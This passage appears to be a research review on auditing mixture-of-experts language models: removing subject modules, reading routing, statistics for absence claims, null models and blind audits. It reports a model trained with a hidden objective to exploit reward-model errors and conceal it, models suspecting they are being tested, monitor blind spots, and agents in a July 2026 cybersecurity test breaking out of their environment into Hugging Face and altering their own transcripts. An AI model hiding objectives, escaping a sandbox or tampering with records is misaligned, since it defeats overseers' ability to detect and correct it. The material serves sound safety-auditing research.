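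The team scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On one topic in a set of children's stories, the model with that topic's module removed scored 0.61, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Without that comparison, 0.61 could look like a failure to remove the topic. At least in that test, though, the model retained nothing about the topic beyond what general knowledge of stories provides.

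GRAM again nearly matched filtering when the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and performance on general text stayed near that of an ordinary model. Removal also held up against a limited attacker who finetuned the model on about half a million tokens. Gradually raising a module's output from zero restored performance on its subject without changing performance on general text, which is good evidence that the module does its assigned job. Modules also worked in combination, so four modules give 16 versions of the model, although the team had never trained it with all of them running on labelled text.

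A simpler method did nearly as well. The team trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter) for each subject. But when half the training data had no labels, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. The team created this condition by dropping the labels from half the data, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous material in unusual wording. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

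Removal also became more effective in larger models when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, though, larger models were still better at the removed subjects, so turning off the virology module does not put a fixed limit on a model's virology knowledge. None of these methods can cleanly separate subjects that share most of their content, such as vaccine research and parts of weapons research.

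### Experts that start with a specialism

A developer can first train each expert for its assigned job and then train the whole model normally, instead of restricting learning throughout. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer of an existing language model to create language, logic, social and world-knowledge experts, modeled on four networks in the human brain. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model had assigned each sentence to one of the four. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples, with nothing to keep the experts to their assigned jobs.

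The experts largely kept their division of labor. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. These effects are more selective than most of those Salomone and colleagues found in Command A+, whose developers had not seeded its experts with subjects.

Removing the language expert, by contrast, caused a significant drop on every benchmark. Its label is accurate, but an auditor could not remove just one ability by switching it off. Some hard reasoning tasks also depended on several experts.

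AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched the model for the units that responded most selectively to language, using a test borrowed from neuroscience. These units were mostly in the language expert in early layers, but mostly in the world-knowledge expert in later layers. Selective response is only correlational evidence of what a unit does, but a monitor that read the language expert alone would miss the units in the world-knowledge expert.

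### An exact record of one influence on routing

Two designs from 2026 leave experts' subjects to training and make other things easier to inspect. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, add a list of 128 numbers, the state $s$, which only the routers read. Each layer adds a learned update $\Delta s_\ell$ to it. The state's contribution to the router's preference for expert $a$ over expert $b$ at layer $L$ is then an exact sum over earlier layers:

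$$(W_a - W_b)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell<L} (W_a - W_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell,$$

where $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the router's weights on the state. Suppose the state has two coordinates, $W_a - W_b = (2,-1)$, and three layers have added $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.4)$ and $(0.1, -0.2)$. They contributed $1.0$, $-0.4$ and $0.4$, so the state favours expert $a$ by 1.0. An auditor can trace that preference to particular layers without estimating anything.

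Trained routers rely on the state. Setting its contribution to zero changed which two experts ran in 88% of decisions in one family of models and 70% in the other. These figures overstate how much the routers use information about the particular token, because zeroing also removes any constant effect the state has on routing. But a probe could predict later routing from the state with about 80% accuracy, so the state does vary with the text.

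However, the state is not the only part of the network that does its job. Routers still read the ordinary activations, and a probe on a 128-number summary of those activations predicted later routing slightly better than the state did. The layer with the largest entry in the record is also not always the one that matters most, and removing its update usually had little effect on the model's predictions. Across earlier layers, the correlation between a layer's recorded contribution and the effect of removing its update was 0.37 in one family and 0.82 in the other. For a score that also used gradients, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.89.

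An auditor can use the record to find where part of a routing decision came from, but not what the chosen expert does. Javat and Kazakov don't claim that the record fully explains why a router chose an expert, that the state's coordinates mean anything, or that the design makes a model safer.

### Experts simple enough to read

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) make each expert so small that its weights suggest a label. Each of the 1,024 experts in a layer reads the activations along one direction and writes along another. The router gives every token and every expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts closest in angle to the token. To label an expert, they check which words its output direction makes more likely. For one expert these were "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and for another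 they were European capitals.

The paper describes such experts as "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has only one meaning. The construction guarantees that each expert has a single output direction, but that direction can promote many unrelated words. The team inspected the experts and found that about 15% had one clear subject and 65% were mixed.

Blocking the expert for time words made those words 34% less likely on suitable prompts, and blocking one for place names made place names 23% less likely. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" did almost nothing, probably because the router rarely selected them on those prompts. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 1% of experts run at a time, so a random one would rarely be running anyway. A better control would block a different expert that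 was running on the same prompt.

The team also moved tokens towards an expert's position. Moving them towards the time expert raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. But moving a token changes its distance to every expert in the layer, so the whole effect can't be attributed to one expert. Rewriting an expert's output direction is a more specific test. Doing this to the place-name expert cut the probability of place names by 46% and had no effect on control prompts.

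Steering was similarly strong with an ordinary router, so the geometry makes experts easier to find but not easier to control. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that their results extend to large models, more complex experts or more varied text. They also note that steering had much smaller effects, around 20%, for military and legal words, which are closer to what an auditor would care about.

### Cost and scale

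| Method | Cost in performance | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention training | None reported | BERT, about 110 million parameters |
| Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues | Loss on general text up 0.03 after repair | 0.7 billion |
| Reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues | 5% to 6% more computing for the same general performance | 254 million |
| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | Up to 10% more active feedforward weights; little loss on general text | 5 billion |
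| Seeded experts, AlKhamissi and colleagues | None against a similar model without seeding | Built from a 3-billion-parameter model |
| Persistent state, Javat and Kazakov | Under 1% more computing; perplexity changed by 0.2% or less | 1.4 billion |
| Geometric routing, Ternovtsii and Bilak | Perplexity of 33.9, against 32.8 with an ordinary router | 84 million |

The baselines differ, so the performance losses are not strictly comparable, but none is large. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), which isolates knowledge by source rather than subject, also found no loss, with an average accuracy of 0.560 on four benchmarks against 0.555 for a standard model of the same size.

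Scale is the bigger gap in the evidence. The largest model here is about a fortieth the size of Command A+, and the GRAM results at 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single training run. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, has not applied it to any production model and is unsure whether it will.

Nobody knows yet how further training to follow instructions affects GRAM's modules. The seeded experts kept their specialisms through a long period of ordinary training, which is encouraging. But even if the virology module keeps its specialism, the shared weights could also learn some virology, and removing the module would leave that knowledge in the model. Developers who rely on removal therefore need to repeat the removal test on the model they release.

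## What an audit can claim when the assignment is not unique

Most auditors work with a model whose developer never assigned jobs to its modules. Several explanations of the model's behaviour will usually fit the evidence, and more testing may not narrow them to one. The auditor can still draw some conclusions, because explanations that assign a job to different modules may imply the same result from removing two modules together.

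The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, for problems such as surveys that some people don't answer. Suppose 80% of a sample reply, and 60% of those say yes, which is 48% of the whole sample. The share who would say yes is 48% if everyone who didn't reply would have said no, and 68% if they would all have said yes. The survey can't determine the exact share without an assumption about the missing people. It does establish that more than 40% of the sample would say yes, whatever the others would have said, but not that a majority would.

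An auditor can treat rival explanations of a network in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class of explanations instead of one arbitrary member. The evidence supports a conclusion if it holds under every explanation in the class. In the network where nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy the input, three circuits fit perfectly on ordinary inputs.

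| Conclusion | "$A$ only" | "$B$ only" | "$A$ and $B$" | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking $A$ stops the behaviour | True | False | False | No |
| Blanking $A$ and $B$ together stops the behaviour | True | True | True | Yes |
| The network has two working pathways | False | False | True | No |

An auditor who only wants to switch the behaviour off can blank both nodes without ever finding out which circuit is right.

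Agreement of this kind depends on which explanations the auditor considers. If the list contains only "$A$ only" and "$B$ only", both imply that the network has a single pathway, which is wrong. Nobody can list every explanation of a large model, so in practice the auditor samples them by repeating the search with different settings. The sample should include explanations that fit almost as well as the best one, since measurement error could account for a small difference in fit. One explanation that contradicts a conclusion is enough to withdraw support from it, but even if every explanation in the sample supports the conclusion, the searches may have missed one that does not.

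### A module does a job

The claim "expert 17 contributes to medical answers" can hold even when explanations differ considerably. If ten searches return ten different circuits that all include expert 17, the claim holds across the sample. The claim "medical answers depend on expert 17 alone" requires every adequate explanation to include expert 17. The most direct test of this second claim is to repeat the search with expert 17 excluded and see whether it still finds a good circuit.

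Both versions need interventions on the audited network. The auditor should remove the expert, both alone and together with possible backups, and compare the damage with that from removing other experts that were running on the same prompts. The auditor should also replace the expert's values with its values from other inputs. Repeating the search on resampled prompts shows how much of the disagreement is noise. The auditor doesn't need to retrain the model if the claim concerns one released checkpoint.

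### A capability is absent

One good finding can establish that a capability is present, but to claim that it is absent, an auditor must show that every adequate explanation leaves it out and give a reason to think the search would have found it. Developers do make claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

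Suppose an auditor trains five sparse autoencoders on a model, and none of them has a feature for designing toxins. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the feature is real, each run finds it with probability 0.3. If the runs are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

$$(1-0.3)^5 = 0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

An auditor who began with a 50% belief that the feature was real should now have a belief of about 14%:

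$$\frac{0.5\times0.17}{0.5\times0.17 + 0.5\times1} \approx 0.14.$$

That is some reassurance, but not much if the capability is dangerous. An audit would need nine runs to bring the probability of a complete miss below 5%, and 13 to bring it below 1%.

The auditor also needs evidence for the 0.3 detection rate. One way to get it is to train known features into copies of the model and count how many the tool finds. If it finds 6 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 0.12 to 0.54, so the probability that five runs all miss could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.53. A planted feature may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

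Independence is harder to defend. Runs with different seeds usually share the same training text, layer, dictionary size and labelling procedure. Suppose each run finds half of the features of this kind with probability 0.6 and can never find the other half, because the training text does not activate them. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but the probability that five runs all miss a randomly chosen feature is now

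$$0.5\times 0.4^5 + 0.5\times 1 \approx 0.51.$$

More runs of the same kind can never bring this below 0.5. Some real features may also be easier to detect than others, since about half of those in the GPT-2 experiments reappeared almost every time and a tenth hardly ever did.

In one documented case, an SAE had a blind spot that came from its training text, so SAEs trained on the same text with new seeds would have shared it. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Haiku learned about these errors from made-up documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents audited this version of Haiku. The agents could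 find the objective with an SAE trained on text that included those documents, but failed when the SAE's training text left them out.

The choice of layer can also create a blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. When an NLA was trained on activations from just before the middle of the network, its descriptions mentioned reward-model errors. When one was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions did not mention the errors, although they often mentioned the specific habits that resulted from them.

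To support a claim that a capability is absent, an auditor should vary the text, layer and type of tool as well as the seed. They should also try to bring the capability out by training the model briefly on relevant examples, and compare the result with a model that never had it. Even a complete list of features would not replace this test, because the model might combine several harmless-looking features to do something dangerous.

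Anthropic supports its claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes behind the current models, and an alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to conclude "very unlikely" is reasonable to the extent that the four could fail separately. Some might fail together if models had learned to recognise tests, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

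### An alarm will catch a behaviour

An alarm only has to go off whenever the behaviour occurs, so it can monitor a module that does not cause the behaviour, as long as the module's activity stays correlated with it in use. The alarm could miss the behaviour if the network has a second way of producing it that bypasses the alarm. An auditor can look for one by suppressing the monitored module and checking whether the behaviour still occurs. People should also try to produce the behaviour without setting off the alarm.

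Because the alarm will use one fixed SAE, the auditor learns little by retraining the SAE and more by repeating the test with new phrasings and new attacks. If the alarm catches the behaviour in all of 300 independent test cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of similar cases. That bound may not hold against an attacker, who will look for cases unlike the ones tested.

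An alarm can also miss things because it samples only part of a response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, reading 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response. On an evaluation about blackmail, this flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written remarks did. If suspicion appeared in 1% of the tokens, 50 random tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. Reading every token might not have been enough, because the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the written remarks did not mention a test.

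### Removing a module removes a behaviour

A non-unique assignment weakens claims about removal least, because the auditor can test them by removing the module. If the behaviour stops and does not return, it matters little whether another explanation would have named a different module.

It is hard to establish that the behaviour stays stopped after the removal. A backup pathway may work only on certain prompts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that researchers do not know in advance which interventions will expose such pathways. The auditor therefore has to test many phrasings after the removal, and also try to restore the behaviour with brief further training. The claim that nobody could restore it is also an absence claim, so one failed attempt is weak evidence. Several attempts with different data, by people with different ideas, are stronger evidence than the same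 attempt repeated with several seeds.

If the behaviour persists, the auditor can remove every module that appears in any of the rival explanations, as in the pooled circuit searches, and measure what else stops working.

### A finding carries over to the next version

For this claim, the auditor needs results from repeated training runs. A developer can train a small model ten times and check whether the finding holds each time, but may train its largest model only once. The next best evidence is a record of earlier updates. If a monitor kept working through five updates in a row, the true probability of it still working after an update could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. This calculation assumes the updates are alike, but a new, larger model is a bigger change than a round of extra training. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capabilities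 and tendencies with scale as another of its limitations.

The auditor should report the finding and hand over the test, including its prompts, comparison modules and pass mark, so that someone can rerun it on a new version of the network.

### Null models and reporting steps

An auditor can find a plausible explanation in a network that contains nothing to explain. To guard against this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole analysis again on null models, which are comparison systems known to lack the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the explanation's score on the audited network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores on $B$ null models, the $p$-value is

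$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.0099. Twenty are too few if the auditor tests many modules. For example, an auditor who tests ten modules and divides the threshold by ten to correct for multiple tests needs a $p$-value of 0.005 or less, and so at least 199 null models.

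In one demonstration, the team trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. Failing to beat the random copies is not evidence that a layer lacks this information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

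The meaning of a positive result depends on the choice of null. In a test of whether Pythia-160M represents geography, the team kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the locations of places. The output of the random layers explained about 38%, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than that. This supports the claim that the trained layers preserve and sharpen geographic information, much of which is already in the word vectors.

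Other nulls include randomising a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained checkpoint. Several need at most one extra run of the network. These nulls protect against false discoveries but cannot distinguish between rival assignments. In the two-pathway network, "$A$ only" and "$B$ only" would outperform random networks by the same margin.

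The paper therefore makes null models one step in a longer procedure. It asks researchers to:

- state the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they will consider and how they will measure error;
- report how much error remains in the best explanation;
- say whether the evidence leaves one explanation or several, and report all of them if it leaves several;
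- measure uncertainty by resampling and by varying seeds, data sets, checkpoints and analysis choices;
- compare the result with null models;
- say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

An analyst could follow every step and still compare a favoured explanation only with a few that it beats, but readers would at least see which explanations were compared. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses for later testing.

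### Disclosing the assumptions

Few researchers seem to list their assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what would make that inference valid. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

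Lin and Liu then had two people code a sample of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score in place of the missing assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

The second sample adds less than it seems to because its coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, and could hardly have noticed a section in the main text. They also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The sample of ten is limited too, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and used one coder, and they do not claim to have measured how common the problem is. Still, the ten papers include some of the field's best-known work, and readers can check for themselves whether the section is missing.

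The proposed rule has five parts. Researchers should state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if it is, name the strategy that identifies the cause. They should list their assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption, they should offer a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a result that would count against it. They should then explain how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

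An auditor could apply the same rule to a claim that a group of experts produces a model's refusals. One assumption would be that no other group can take over, which the auditor would test by removing the group and checking whether any refusals remain. If some did, the auditor could claim only that the group is sufficient for refusals, which would not justify monitoring that group alone. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, so reviewers would have to judge whether the tests are serious.

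### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

Many researchers would say uniqueness is the wrong goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to working on specific safety problems, and now measures progress by results on test tasks. Nanda's first example in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's study of whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet noticed that it was being tested.

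A case from Claude Opus 4.6 supports this view. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left untranslated. NLA descriptions often contain false details, and a different description might have worked just as well. Neither problem undermined the conclusion, because it rested on faulty training data that the team could inspect directly.

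*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the interest in usefulness but points out that a benchmark of usefulness with no null model or estimate of uncertainty can also reward an artefact. An explanation's usefulness also depends on the task. A direction that steers a network well can be a poor guide to which parts to prune, as the dormant-pathway example showed.

The pragmatic view seems right when the auditor can check the result directly, as with a removal or a faulty data set. It helps less with claims that something is absent, because there is nothing to check. In those cases, an auditor can at best learn how often a method finds problems that someone else knows are there.

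### Blind audits

A blind audit tests whether auditors can find a flaw that developers trained into a model, without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that exploits reward-model errors. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

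This is encouraging evidence that auditors can find a planted objective, although four teams are a small sample. It does not show how much the internal evidence contributed, because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two by repeating the audit with AI agents. The made-up documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the target had learned to act on 47 of them and to hide this. Each agent could talk to the target and use some combination of an NLA, an SAE and a search tool for the training data. An agent succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

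Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to any training data. The SAE did not reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model, so an auditor could have described one habit correctly and missed its cause. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the made-up documents, did better than agents that could also search data from later training, because agents with both mostly searched the later data.

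The result needs to be read with caution, partly because the agents audited only one target. The NLA also began as a copy of that target, so it already contained some information from the made-up documents. The team changed an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which was sensible but favours tools that supply such evidence. And because the target always had a hidden objective, the exercise did not measure how often the agents would falsely report one in an ordinary model.

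### What current audits rest on

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to measure how often the model suspected a test without saying so. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary internal coding sessions, the measure flagged two of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

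Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered them away from it. It also fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic.

They do not claim that the figures are calibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean a 20% belief. This is a natural case for partial identification. If the measure rises with the model's suspicion along some unknown curve, it shows which of two evaluations arouses more suspicion, but not how much more. Even the ranking is not fully reliable, since the measure fell short on the blackmail evaluation.

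Later audits make stronger claims. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published document on the model's testing. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The judge gave 43% of transcripts such a score, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

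The post objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much, or in what direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair because a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice is a causal claim. Testing it would require suppressing the awareness, rerunning the same scenarios and comparing what the model does.

Behavioural evidence can still outweigh everything else in the overall verdict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

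Outside investigators may have no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

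Transcripts may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now works more on monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate these monitors as well as deploy them, so auditors should not yet assume they are reliable.
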